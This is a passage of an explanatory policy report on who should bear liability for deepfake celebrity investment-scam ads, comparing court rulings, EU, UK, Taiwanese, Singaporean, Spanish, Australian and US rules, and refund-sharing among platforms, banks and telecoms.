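Liability can be limited to reported ads without requiring the victim of a deepfake to report every copy. Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German doctor and television presenter, found a deepfake on Facebook in which he appeared to advertise a weight-loss product. Meta removed the video when he reported it, but took down an almost identical one only after he complained again, according to heise online's *Doctor wins in court*. A regional court refused his request for an order covering all such copies. On 4 March 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt ruled that once a platform has been notified of the first copy, it must look for and remove equivalent ones.

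According to Hirschhausen's law firm, SKW Schwarz, the court counted a copy as equivalent if it had the same text and images but a different resolution, size, crop, colour filter or frame. Copies with changed typographic symbols or an added caption also counted if the overall meaning stayed the same. The court considered this duty reasonable and technically feasible.

This duty can coexist with the EU's ban on general monitoring because the platform is looking for copies of a specific reported video. It can turn that video into a digital fingerprint that changes little when someone crops or recompresses the video, and then compare new uploads with it. The software may scan every upload, but the platform has already decided that the original is unlawful and doesn't have to judge every other ad on its site. A news report that shows the clip with the caption "This is a fake" would match the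 fingerprint but have a different meaning, so a person might need to check it.

The Frankfurt rule could save people impersonated in investment scams a great deal of work. The more than 1,700 ads that impersonated Martin Wolf came from far fewer originals, so he might have needed to send only one notice for each original, perhaps a few dozen at most. The rule would not clearly cover a new video in which he recommended a different investment, or one that used the same script with another celebrity's face.

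The Frankfurt court had taken a similar approach in 2024, in a case about a meme that attributed an invented quotation to the politician Renate Künast. Facebook had to use automated methods to find variants, but the court did not consider its failure to do so serious enough to justify monetary compensation, according to the law firm Heuking (2024). The Hirschhausen decision came in urgent proceedings and allowed no further appeal, so Germany's highest civil court did not review it. Two weeks before the Hirschhausen decision, that court had paused the appeal in the Künast case to wait for the EU's *Russmedia* ruling (Etteldorf, 2025, *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks’ liability for memes*). The duty protects the person in the video, and a viewer who lost money would need a separate claim.

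### Copies that outrun notices

Critics answer that fraudsters can produce new ads faster than people can report them. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to put in place measures to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam ads, often automatically, and that its reporting tools were inadequate (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta "firmly" rejected these findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and can still contest them.

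Notices can get many ads removed when an organisation reports whole networks. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian research centre, is a "trusted flagger", whose reports platforms must prioritise under the DSA. In 2025, its reports led Meta to take down 26,255 Facebook pages that had run an estimated 5.9 million ads, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). But those ads already had an estimated combined reach of 2.34 billion, or about 400 per ad. At the 2.8 pence per person that the Sunak campaign paid, reaching 400 people would cost about £11, so a fraudster loses little when one ad is removed.

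Faster removal reduces the number of scam ads running at once, but it cannot stop fraudsters from launching more. If a fraudster launches one ad an hour and the platform removes each ad after six hours, six ads will be running at any time. If the platform removes each ad within an hour, only one will be running, but the fraudster can restore the total to six by launching six ads an hour. The Frankfurt rule could block near-identical copies almost immediately, but a fraudster with AI software can change the script, the celebrity or the supposed investment, and the platform then has no duty to act on the new version until it learns of it.

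Someone must also see each new version and recognise it as a fraud. Lewis never saw most of the ads that used his face, and Karen thought the one she saw was news.

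## The case for regulating how platforms check and remove ads

After a platform removes one ad, a fraudster can launch another within the hour, so many regulators and some lawyers would judge a platform on how it admits advertisers, screens their ads and handles complaints. They favour a systemic duty, a legal duty to assess and reduce a risk across a whole service. A regulator enforces it, so nobody has to sue over a single ad.

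Regulating how platforms check and remove ads resembles workplace safety law. A factory owner must look for dangers and reduce them before anyone gets hurt, and an inspector can step in without waiting for an injured worker to sue. The law professor Lorna Woods and William Perrin, a former civil servant, drew on that model when they proposed a "duty of care" for social networks in 2018. Their work influenced Britain's Online Safety Act.

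### What a regulator can see

Karen gave the fraudsters her contact details on the day she first saw their ads, so removing the ads a day later would not have helped her. Checking who was placing the ads before they ran might have protected her. Figures that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published in September 2026 show that over two quarters, TikTok removed 45,063 scam ads that authorities had reported and took action against 784 advertisers, or about one for every 57 ads. Some of those advertisers may have come back under other names, but stopping one at the start could still prevent dozens of ads.

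A regulator can also examine evidence that an individual victim never sees. Suppose again that 10,000 of a platform's million ads are fraudulent and that its software catches 95% of them. Someone deceived by one of the 500 that got through can prove that the ad was a scam, but that doesn't show whether the platform was careless. A regulator can demand figures for the whole service, compare them with last year's, and ask why a rival does better.

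Court rulings can also leave platforms with conflicting rules. *Suddeth* and *Bouck*, the two Californian decisions on Meta's advertising software, reached opposite results on the same day. A regulator can set the same requirements for every large platform and revise them when fraudsters change tactics. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) notes that no major platform has adopted all the measures it proposes.

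Ofcom doubts that platforms will do enough to stop scam ads on their own. Users bear most of the losses, while extra checks cost the platform money and make it harder for honest businesses to buy ads. Google and Meta also have most of the British market for search and display advertising, so they risk losing few customers to a safer competitor.

### What victims get

The main weakness of a systemic duty is that it may do nothing for people who have already lost money. A fine on Meta would go to public funds, and Karen would still have had to recover her money from her bank.

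In the EU, Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of its duties under the act. But a victim has to show that the breach caused her own loss. Suppose that proper checks on advertisers would have stopped 40% of the scam ads a platform ran. The ad that deceived her would probably have run even with those checks, so a court that decides on the balance of probabilities could reject her claim. Every other victim could lose for the same reason, even though the platform's breach allowed 40% of the ads to run.

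The Online Safety Act contains no comparable right to compensation. Its duty is to prevent future scams, so British victims would have to rely on other laws to recover their losses.

### The Commission's finding against Meta

The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. This duty is separate from the hosting exemption, so a platform can breach the duty even if it removes every ad that people report.

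The European Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024. On 3 December 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. It said millions of these ads had been displayed billions of times in the EU.

The Commission's first allegation is that Meta, in its risk assessments, did not properly evaluate how likely scam ads were or how much harm they did, and did not look closely enough at tactics that scammers used repeatedly. One tactic was to use AI-generated or manipulated footage in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment, as in the fake Sunak ads. Deepfakes are only one example in the broader case about scam ads, and the Commission has not made a separate finding on them.

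The second alleged failure is that Meta did too little to reduce the risk. The Commission says the risk remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments, which suggests that the company did not learn from experience. A regulator can use this kind of evidence but a victim usually can't, because it comes from comparing a company's own reports over several years. The published summary gives no figures on how well Meta's individual safeguards worked, so outsiders cannot yet check how strong the evidence is.

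The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for example by verifying advertisers, and to make it easy for users to report suspected scams in large numbers. It also suggests better training and resources for human reviewers, and more effective systems for detecting scam ads and acting on them.

The Commission also suggests that Meta exchange warning signs with banks and other trusted organisations before a scam spreads. In Karen's case, Facebook had the ad and Halifax could see the payments, but neither had both pieces of information. A bank that noticed several customers paying the same suspicious account after clicking on similar ads could alert the platform. The Commission gives these measures as examples, so Meta could propose others that work as well.

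Meta rejected the findings. It told the Associated Press that it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year. It also pointed to its ad removals, advertiser verification and AI tools for catching fake celebrity endorsements. Its response shows that Meta removes scams on a large scale, but doesn't address the charge that the company failed to study the risk and adapt to it.

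Consumer groups had pressed the Commission to move faster. BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* draws on evidence from 13 groups in the European consumer federation's network. They found that Meta had turned down their reports on nearly 43% of the ads they flagged as illegal. The groups chose which ads to report, and some of their judgements may have been wrong, so the figure can't be applied to all user reports. BEUC also wants the Commission to investigate TikTok and Google, against which its members filed complaints in May 2026.

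Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. If the Commission still believes Meta broke the law, it can issue a formal decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta could instead offer binding commitments to settle the case, and could challenge any fine in the EU courts.

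The DSA sets no deadline for a decision. In its case against X, the Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed a €120 million fine almost seventeen months later. At that pace, Meta would not face a fine until the spring of 2028, four years after the investigation began.

### Britain's duties on fraudulent ads

The Online Safety Act has a systemic duty specifically for paid scam ads. According to Ofcom's *Legal framework* (2026), large social networks must use proportionate systems designed to prevent people from encountering fraudulent ads, minimise how long any that get through stay online, and remove ads swiftly once the platform knows about them. Large search engines have equivalent duties.

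An ad counts as fraudulent if the platform is paid for it and it amounts to one of the listed offences, which include fraud by false representation and illegal financial promotion. The ad with the cloned presenter would probably be both. Illegal financial promotion is easier for a platform to check, because an investment ad from an unauthorised firm can be illegal even if the celebrity in it is real.

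The duties cover social networks that use software to recommend content and have at least 34 million British users, or at least 7 million if users can also forward or share content. They also cover search services with more than 7 million users. Ofcom (2026) published the register of covered services on 10 July, with a draft code of nearly 40 measures.

Several of the code's measures target steps in the scam. To stop fraudsters from hijacking accounts, the code would require stronger security and a quick way for owners to report a takeover. Platforms would have to check that a person opening an advertising account works for the business they claim to represent, and that anyone advertising financial services is legally allowed to. They would also have to ban advertisers who post fraudulent ads and stop them from returning. A platform that offers AI tools for making ads would have to test whether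 fraudsters could misuse them.

The code would also address Martin Lewis's complaint that he never saw most of the ads with his face on them. Platforms would keep a library of ads that outside experts could search, and open a dedicated channel for trusted organisations to report what they found. Ofcom's *Consultation at a glance* also lists performance targets for reviewers and a named person in the company who would be accountable for compliance.

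Under the Act, a platform that adopts a code's recommended measures counts as having met the corresponding duties, even if a scam ad gets through. This gives platforms certainty and reduces their incentive to reject every doubtful ad. It also makes the duty weaker than a broadcaster's, which a single misleading ad can breach. If the measures are inadequate, Ofcom has to revise the code before it can demand more of platforms that follow it.

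A platform's duties also depend on how much control it has over the ads it shows. If a service fills its ad space through outside intermediaries and lacks the control to carry out a measure, the draft code would require it to use all reasonable endeavours to come as close as possible to doing so.

Woods and Antoniou conclude that the Act introduces vital duties but leaves gaps in the oversight of these outside delivery systems. Which?'s *Big Tech must tackle scam ads or face fines* gives the example of a deepfake of Sir Richard Branson, which its investigators found promoting a quack cure for diabetes on popular news websites. These duties would not apply to an ordinary news website, because it is neither a social network nor a search engine.

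### A code that is still a draft

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but its duties on paid scam ads were still not in force in December 2026. Ofcom's consultation closed on 2 October. It plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027, and Parliament must approve the code before it takes effect. Ofcom promised a separate consultation in autumn 2026 on software that detects fraudulent ads. Once the duties apply, Ofcom will be able to fine the largest companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue, though Which? reports that Meta is fighting Ofcom in court to reduce the possible fines.

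Rocio Concha of Which? called the delay "very problematic" because AI is making scams more sophisticated. Ofcom estimates that victims in Britain lose more than £200 million a year to scams that use such ads. If the code would prevent even a tenth of those losses, each year of delay costs victims about £20 million.

Platforms already have duties on fraud, but these leave a gap for paid ads. When an MP asked in April about the period before the advertising duties take effect, a minister replied that platforms must already reduce the risk of criminals using their services (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). But Ofcom describes the duties now in force as covering fraudulent content that is not part of a paid ad.

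The government's wider plan, the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026), does little to change this. The law firm CMS notes in *Stop! What should organisations Think of the new UK Fraud Strategy?* that the strategy contains no specific proposals for new duties on social media companies and relies on existing arrangements such as the Online Safety Act. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Online platforms, telecom providers targeted in UK's anti-fraud strategy* that platforms could face legislation if they do too little. The strategy also sets up a partnership with the online advertising industry, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2026).

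Victims would get a Fraud Victims Charter in 2027. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, says the charter would set national standards for response times, care and advice. These standards could have spared Karen some distress, but they would not have required Meta to repay her.

On 1 December 2026, the government backed Ofcom's proposals. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, said people would expect a scam ad on television to come off the air immediately, but that on social media "the position seems to be different", according to Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*. Her comparison was about removing ads, but Ofcom's code would also bring platforms a little closer to television, where ads are checked before broadcast. Platforms would have to check the advertiser, though nobody would have to clear each ad.

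### Taiwan's fines for individual ads

Taiwan already enforces detailed rules on advertisers. Its Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, passed in July 2024, covers large platforms run by Google, Meta, TikTok and LINE, a messaging service. The government extended the act to Threads, Meta's text-based network, from September 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025).

Since January 2025, platforms in Taiwan have had to verify both the advertiser and whoever pays for the ad, and to disclose their identities to viewers. The strictness of the check depends on the risk, according to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners. A platform might send a one-time password or compare bank account details. These duties still apply when an ad arrives through an automated network, so Taiwan makes less allowance than Britain for platforms that don't control their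 supply of ads.

Platforms must also ask advertisers to declare any deepfake of a person, and must label ads that contain one. A fraudster will not declare a deepfake, so this rule does little without the identity checks. When the authorities notify a platform of a suspected scam ad, or the platform learns of one itself, it has 24 hours to remove or block the ad. It must also suspend the advertiser's account for a reasonable period and give the police information about who placed and funded the ad.

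Fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about US$345,000). For serious or persistent breaches, the government can restrict a platform's traffic or block access to it.

Enforcement started slowly. Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam ads in the first quarter of 2025, but police complained of an "endless loop" because Meta acted only when notified, according to Taiwan News. In May the government imposed its first fine under the law, of NT$1 million, because Meta had failed to disclose who was behind two Facebook ads, the Taipei Times reported. On 30 June it fined Meta NT$15 million for 23 more cases, which the ministry blamed on a "major systematic oversight", according to the same paper. That is about US$22,000 per case, roughly 190 times the cost of running one of the Sunak ads.

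In August, Taiwan fined Meta another NT$2.5 million for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Taipei Times reported that Taipei's city government had notified the company of 1,763 infractions between 18 June and 14 July, and that Meta had failed to remove false ads in 77 of those cases. If Meta removed the rest on time, it met the deadline in about 96% of cases.

Even if a platform always complies, a scam ad has time to work, because someone must first find it and send a notice. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows* explains that the city had been sending Meta paper notices every one or two days. An ad that officials found just after one notice went out could run for two more days before the 24-hour takedown period began. The ministry has been moving these notices to an electronic system.

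By September 2026, the ministry was emphasising cooperation with platforms. It gives them examples of fraud, which they use to train their detection software, and wants them to do more to stop banned advertisers from returning. Meta reported removing 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, although removals alone do not show whether people now see fewer of them.

Taiwan's law also addresses the main weakness of systemic duties. A platform that breaks its duties on fraudulent ads can be jointly liable with the advertiser to people who believed the ad, so a victim could seek the full loss from Meta without finding the fraudster. This puts more pressure on platforms than Ofcom's code would, but gives them a reason to remove too many ads. The same law protects a platform from damages claims if it harms an honest advertiser while complying, for example by suspending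 a suspicious account.

### Singapore's order to Meta

Singapore used a more targeted power under its Online Criminal Harms Act, which lets the authorities order a particular company to adopt specific safeguards. In September 2025, the police issued the first such order. It required Meta to act against Facebook ads, accounts, profiles and business pages impersonating senior government figures. The measures included stronger facial recognition and faster review of reports from users in Singapore.

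Meta had until the end of that month to comply. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse would be a crime punishable by a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction. Singapore had not announced any prosecution of Meta under the order by the end of 2025.

The order took effect in days, while Britain has spent years writing its code. The order could be issued quickly because it addressed one company and one kind of impersonation, and a platform can find a known politician's face more easily than it can judge every investment offer. But its narrow scope also made it easy to avoid. A fraudster whose ads impersonating a minister stopped working could impersonate a footballer instead, which the original order did not cover.

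### Spain's check on investment advertisers

Spain's 2023 securities markets law requires platforms that run ads for investment services to check that the advertiser has permission to offer them and is not on a regulator's warning list. The rule applies regardless of who appears in the ad. An employee or software can make these checks using official registers, without deciding whether a video is real.

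In November 2025, Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, fined X €5 million for running ads for Quantum AI, the sham trading platform in the Sunak ads, without making these checks. No victim had to prove that the ads caused a loss, and the regulator did not have to show that anyone at X knew the ads were fraudulent.

A register check alone fails if the fraudster uses a real firm's name. The platform would find the firm on the list and approve the ad unless it also confirmed that the advertiser worked there. Ofcom's draft code therefore combines a check on who is buying the ad with a check on whether they may sell investments.

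X could also raise a wider objection because it runs its European business from Ireland. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Austria could not impose general duties on online platforms established in other member states, since EU law leaves their supervision mainly to their home country. X can ask the Spanish courts to review a CNMV fine, but it is unclear whether this argument would succeed against a rule that covers only investment ads. If it did, Spain would have to rely more on Irish regulators and the Commission.

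### The SCAM Act in Congress

The SCAM Act, the bill from Senators Gallego and Moreno, would combine regulation with lawsuits. Platforms would have to verify advertisers and take other reasonable steps, a duty similar to the British one. Following an FTC-approved detection programme would protect a platform much as following Ofcom's code would.

Unlike the British duties, the bill would let victims sue for damages without waiting for a regulator to bring a case. But if the FTC had approved a platform's programme, victims would find it hard to persuade a court that the platform's precautions were inadequate. Their chances would therefore depend largely on how demanding the FTC was when approving programmes and whether it noticed when they stopped working.

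The SCAM Act is still a bill, so it places no duties on platforms and has produced no penalties. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

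## The case for sharing victims' losses among platforms, banks and telecoms

Karen lost £2,350 to a scam that used the services of several companies. Facebook showed her the ads, a phone company carried the calls, Halifax transferred the money out of her account and Crypto.com received most of it. Supporters of shared liability think the firms involved in a scam like this should repay the victim, each according to what it failed to do. That would compensate victims directly, which a fine on a platform does not. It would also recognise that other companies besides Meta had a chance to stop the scam.

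### Britain's refunds from payment firms

Britain already splits these losses, but only between payment firms. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund customers tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer. The industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud because the victim authorises the payment. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the rule covers transfers over Faster Payments, Britain's system for near-instant payments between banks.

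The firm that sends the money and the firm that receives it each pay half of the refund. The Payment Systems Regulator (2024) chose this split to give both firms a reason to invest in preventing fraud. The sending firm can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. It can also deduct an excess of up to £100, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that contributed to the fraud.

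The Payment Systems Regulator had planned to cap refunds at £415,000 but cut the limit to £85,000 shortly before the rule took effect. According to its *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024), the lower cap covers 99.8% of authorised push payment (APP) scams in full, but those cases make up only 90% of the money lost. The few victims who lose their life savings are therefore the most likely to be only partly refunded.

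Platforms and phone companies contribute nothing to victims' refunds. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, has objected that the reimbursement rule ignores other firms whose services fraudsters use, according to Foot Anstey's *PSR publishes APP scams Reimbursement Policy Statement*. By the time a bank sees a suspicious transfer, a caller may have spent days winning the customer's trust and coaching her to ignore warnings. Martin Lewis and Which? also say platforms lack an incentive to stop scam ads, and refunds paid entirely by banks do not give them one.

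The rule also excludes card payments, transfers abroad, and transfers to an account in the customer's own name, like Karen's to Crypto.com. Since the callers tell victims how to pay, they can choose a payment method that the rule doesn't cover.

### When an EU platform would have to repay a bank

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would let banks recover some refunds from platforms, but for celebrity investment ads the agreed text achieves much less than some reactions suggest. René Repasi, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, called its platform liability rules a "win for the Parliament", according to TechRepublic's *EU Reaches Landmark Deal to Curb Online Payment Fraud*. The consumer federation BEUC also welcomed the rules in *More protection when making payments*.

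The European Parliament's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026) makes a platform repay a bank only if all of the following happened:

1. The platform stored illegal content and lost the hosting exemption by failing to act on what it knew.
2. The content led to a payment that the customer had not authorised, or to one she authorised because a fraudster posed as her own bank, using a phone number, email address or other channel associated with it.
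3. The bank lost money because the regulation required it to refund her.

Most celebrity investment scams do not meet the second condition. The victim makes the payment herself, and the caller claims to be a broker. The right to a refund for bank impersonation does not cover a payment made to a supposed investment adviser (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). If the bank owes no refund, it has nothing to recover from the platform.

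Some cases would still qualify. Karen's callers had her install AnyDesk, and if they had used it to send money without her agreement, the payment would have been unauthorised. A lawyer might also argue that someone deceived by a deepfake never truly consented. The regulation's preamble lends this argument some support by directing courts to consider whether manipulation affected "the integrity of the consent". But it also describes refunding every fraudulent payment as disproportionate, so a court would probably require more than deception.

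Victims of investment scams have a better chance of a refund if their bank made a mistake. The bank would have to bear the loss if it had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud and did not suspend the payment. It would also have to refund a customer if it could not show that both the sending and the receiving firm had monitored the transaction for fraud. The rule on repayment by platforms covers neither refund, so a bank that wanted Meta to contribute would have to sue under national law.

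### Notice and advertiser checks in the EU

When a fraud began with online content, the bank would have to notify the platform without undue delay. The bank would use the Digital Services Act's existing notice procedure, so a clear enough notice would give the platform knowledge of the ad.

A bank that refunded a victim of bank impersonation could recover the money from the platform if she answered the ad after the platform should have removed it, even if a different bank had reported the ad. The bank that reported it probably couldn't recover its refund for an earlier loss.

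Large platforms would also have to set up direct channels for exchanging information with payment firms. Banks would have to share data about suspected fraudsters with one another, including the notices they send to platforms. This could help victims of investment scams even when nobody owes them a refund. If three banks found that their customers had answered the same ad, one detailed notice to the platform could stop the ad from reaching a fourth bank's customers.

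The advertiser checks apply more directly to celebrity investment ads. A very large platform or search engine would have to ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service, including cryptocurrency services, for an authorisation number or similar proof that they were authorised or acting for an authorised firm. Before running the ad, the platform would have to make its best efforts to check this information, for example against official registers, as far as it could do so proportionately with automated tools. If the advertiser supplied nothing, the platform would have to refuse the ad.

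As with Spain's register check, a fraudster could still copy a real firm's details. The regulation makes advertisers solely responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, so a platform might only confirm that the number exists. According to the Council of the European Union, the European Commission would enforce these rules against the largest platforms. X therefore could not object, as it might in Spain, that a national regulator was intruding on Ireland's role.

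None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament plans its final vote for 14 December. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, which would be October or November 2028 if the EU publishes it in January 2027.

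### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

Australia's parliament passed its framework in February 2025, and it covers banks, telecoms and platforms. Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* lists six principles, on governance, prevention, detection, disruption, response and reporting. Three require a company to take "reasonable steps", and a code for each sector will set out more specific steps. A platform that made no serious effort to detect scam ads could therefore be in breach before anyone reported one. Under the EU's repayment rule, it would usually not be liable until it received a notice.

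The duties apply only to sectors the government has designated. It designated all three effective 23 May 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a law firm. The draft designation in the Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025) covered social media, search engines and instant messaging. Including messaging matters because some schemes, such as the one that used a Bank of America strategist's image, move people from an ad into a WhatsApp group. Rules that the Australian Government (2026) made in August exempt some services and define tests based on revenue and the number of active Australian users.

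Most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, and the government expects to add others by the end of that year, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. The government published draft codes in May 2026 and has continued to consult on them. A company could face a penalty of up to A$50 million for each breach, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

A victim seeking compensation would normally complain to the companies first. The government has proposed that people with verified losses below A$3,000 should get their money back automatically, without a full investigation. That would cover a typical first deposit of £250 but not all of Karen's loss. For larger losses, the victim could go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free dispute service that banks, telecoms and platforms in the framework had to join by 1 September 2026. She could also sue for damages.

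With one complaints body for all three sectors, a victim could complain about the platform that ran the ad, the phone company that carried the calls and the bank that sent the money without first having to work out which was most to blame. The ACCC's pending case against Meta will not test this arrangement, because it concerns ads from 2019 and relies on older law.

### Singapore's order of payment

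Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers financial institutions and telecoms but not platforms. It applies to certain phishing scams, in which a fraudster posing as a real organisation gets someone to enter their account details on a fake website and then takes money without authorisation.

Under the framework, each sector has a short list of duties, and there is a fixed order for determining who pays. If the bank failed in one of its duties, such as sending immediate alerts about outgoing payments, it bears the full loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed in one of its own, such as filtering scam texts, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim receives nothing under the framework.

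Singapore's framework does not require anyone to divide blame between companies by percentage. But a bank that missed one alert pays the whole loss, even if the phone company also let the scam message through. The framework excludes platforms and anyone who authorised a payment after answering a deepfake investment ad, so it would not help most victims of these ads.

### Adding the makers of AI software

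The British legal scholars Lui and Miglionico, in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, propose sharing liability among the people who create a deepfake, the developers of the software they used and the platforms that carried it. Developers and platforms would also need a licence before releasing their applications, and could test them under a regulator's supervision. The scholars would add these measures to the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. They argue that the combination could lead platforms and financial firms to share losses.

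The proposal makes most sense for a company that sells voice cloning online. Such a company could ask customers to prove that the speaker has consented, and refuse to clone a prime minister's voice. A developer whose software people download and run on their own computers has much less control, because it cannot see what they make.

Lui and Miglionico acknowledge that deciding each company's share would be difficult, and that victims would struggle to prove what caused their loss. They describe a YouTube livestream in June 2024 in which a deepfake of Elon Musk helped scammers take $50,000 in cryptocurrency in two hours. The scammers also used channels with many subscribers, rebranded them to look like Tesla's and displayed a QR code that moved viewers to their phones. If the developer of the deepfake software were sued, it could argue that the stolen audience contributed more to the losses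 than its software did.

A victim would first have to find out which developer's program made the video, and the clip may not reveal that. The developer could then point out that fraudsters ran similar scams with invented news stories before they had deepfakes. To recover anything, the victim would need to show that they would not have invested without the cloned voice or face.

### Dividing a £10,000 loss

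Suppose someone reports a deepfake ad to a platform with clear proof that it is fake, but the platform leaves it up. Three days later, a man answers the ad. A caller posing as a broker persuades him to transfer £10,000 to an account the fraudsters control at another bank in the same country. He is not grossly negligent, and neither bank recovers any of the money.

Under the British rule, his bank can deduct the £100 excess and refund £9,900. His bank and the receiving firm then pay £4,950 each. If his bank waived the excess, the receiving firm could still take £50 off its half, according to the Payment Systems Regulator.

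Under the EU regulation, he would get nothing from either bank if both had monitored the payment properly and had no good reason to suspect fraud. If his bank had good reason to suspect fraud but let the payment through, it would owe him the full £10,000. The regulation would not make the platform pay, though he could sue it under national law because it has lost its hosting exemption. The platform would be liable for the £10,000 under the regulation only if the caller had posed as his bank and the reported ad had led to the payment.

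Australia has no fixed split like Britain's, and AFCA has yet to decide how to divide a loss under the new duties. The Australian shares in the table are invented, for a case in which all three companies broke their duties and AFCA held the platform responsible for 50% of the loss, the sending bank for 30% and the receiving bank for 20%. All amounts are in pounds for comparison.

| Rule and circumstances | Victim bears | Sending bank pays | Receiving bank pays | Platform pays |
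|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, with the full excess | £100 | £4,950 | £4,950 | £0 |
| EU, both banks did what the regulation requires | £10,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| EU, sending bank ignored good reasons to suspect fraud | £0 | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| EU, caller posed as the victim's bank | £0 | £0 after repayment by the platform | £0 | £10,000 |
| Australia, all three at fault (invented shares) | £0 | £3,000 | £2,000 | £5,000 |
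| Australia, no company at fault | £10,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

If nobody can prove that a company did anything wrong, the victim does best under the British rule. The platform ignored a clear warning in every EU row but pays in only one. Whether it pays depends on what the caller pretended to be, which it could not control and which has little to do with how badly the platform behaved.

### Proving which firm failed

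Dividing a loss by fault requires evidence that the victim doesn't have. The platform has records of which ads he clicked and who had complained about them, the phone company has the call records, and the banks have the payment data. Fraudsters also run many near-identical ads, so a platform could admit ignoring a report about one copy but deny knowing about the one that deceived him.

The British rule avoids this dispute by ignoring fault, but that weakens the incentive to prevent fraud. Suppose extra checks would cost the sending bank £6,000 for each £10,000 loss they prevented. The checks would save more than they cost, but the bank would save only its £4,950 share, so it would lose money by making them. If the bank had to pay the whole loss whenever it skipped a reasonable check, it would have a reason to spend the £6,000.

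The man's bank could refund him quickly and then claim a share from the platform, as British banks already claim half from the receiving firm. He would not have to prove anything about Meta's systems. The bank and Meta would argue about fault later, and both are large enough to afford the dispute. The EU regulation uses this order for bank impersonation scams, and extending it to investment scams would remove the odd result in the table.

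### Careless victims

Guaranteed refunds might make people less careful, and the preamble to the EU regulation gives this as a reason not to refund every fraud. The effect is probably small for someone who believes that Martin Lewis has recommended a bond, because they don't suspect fraud. It could be larger for someone who suspects a scam but is tempted by the promised return. Britain's £100 excess would do little to deter them, since it is only 1% of a £10,000 payment.

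Excluding grossly negligent victims is a stronger safeguard, but banks can overuse it. BEUC says consumers have borne most fraud losses because banks often considered them grossly negligent, even when the tricks were very sophisticated. Under the EU regulation, gross negligence requires "a significant degree of carelessness", such as keeping a card's security details beside the card where a thief could easily find them. Courts could also consider how complex the fraud was and whether the bank had given a clear, specific warning.

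Karen went ahead after Halifax warned her, which would count against her under this test. How much would depend on the content of the warning. A customer learns little from a general message about scams, but a call explaining that brokers who ask for remote access are often fraudsters should make her stop. If the bank had good reason to suspect fraud and failed to suspend the payment, however, the EU regulation would make it bear the loss even if Karen had been careless, unless she had acted fraudulently herself.

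The EU rules on refunding careless customers are also about to change. On 15 October 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for a Polish bank customer who had lost about €700 after entering her login details on a fake banking site. The court's *Payment services* (2026) explains that under current law a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent, and can try to reclaim the money afterwards. The new regulation would let a bank with good grounds for suspecting gross negligence investigate for up to 15 business days before deciding whether to refund the customer.

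### Companies abroad and banks' own interests

A right to compensation is worth little if the company that owes it has no staff or assets in the country. Meta and Google sell ads to businesses in Britain, the EU and Australia, so regulators there have some power over them. A small foreign messaging service or cryptocurrency exchange may have nothing a court can seize. If such a company caused half of a loss, either the victim would lose that half or the other firms would have to cover it.

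Banks also have a financial interest in this debate. If Meta had to pay half of the British refund in the example, the two payment firms would save £4,950 between them. Revolut, a digital bank, commissioned estimates of how many scam ads platforms run. The estimates may be accurate, but Revolut chose what to measure and stands to gain from the results.

The banks are right about platforms, but their argument can obscure the banks' own part in the fraud. In the example, the receiving bank provided the account that the fraudsters used, and the sending bank had the last chance to stop the transfer. If a platform that ignored a notice had to reimburse the banks for every refund, both banks would have less reason to watch for later payments to the same account.

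## Does the platform host the ad or help to make it?

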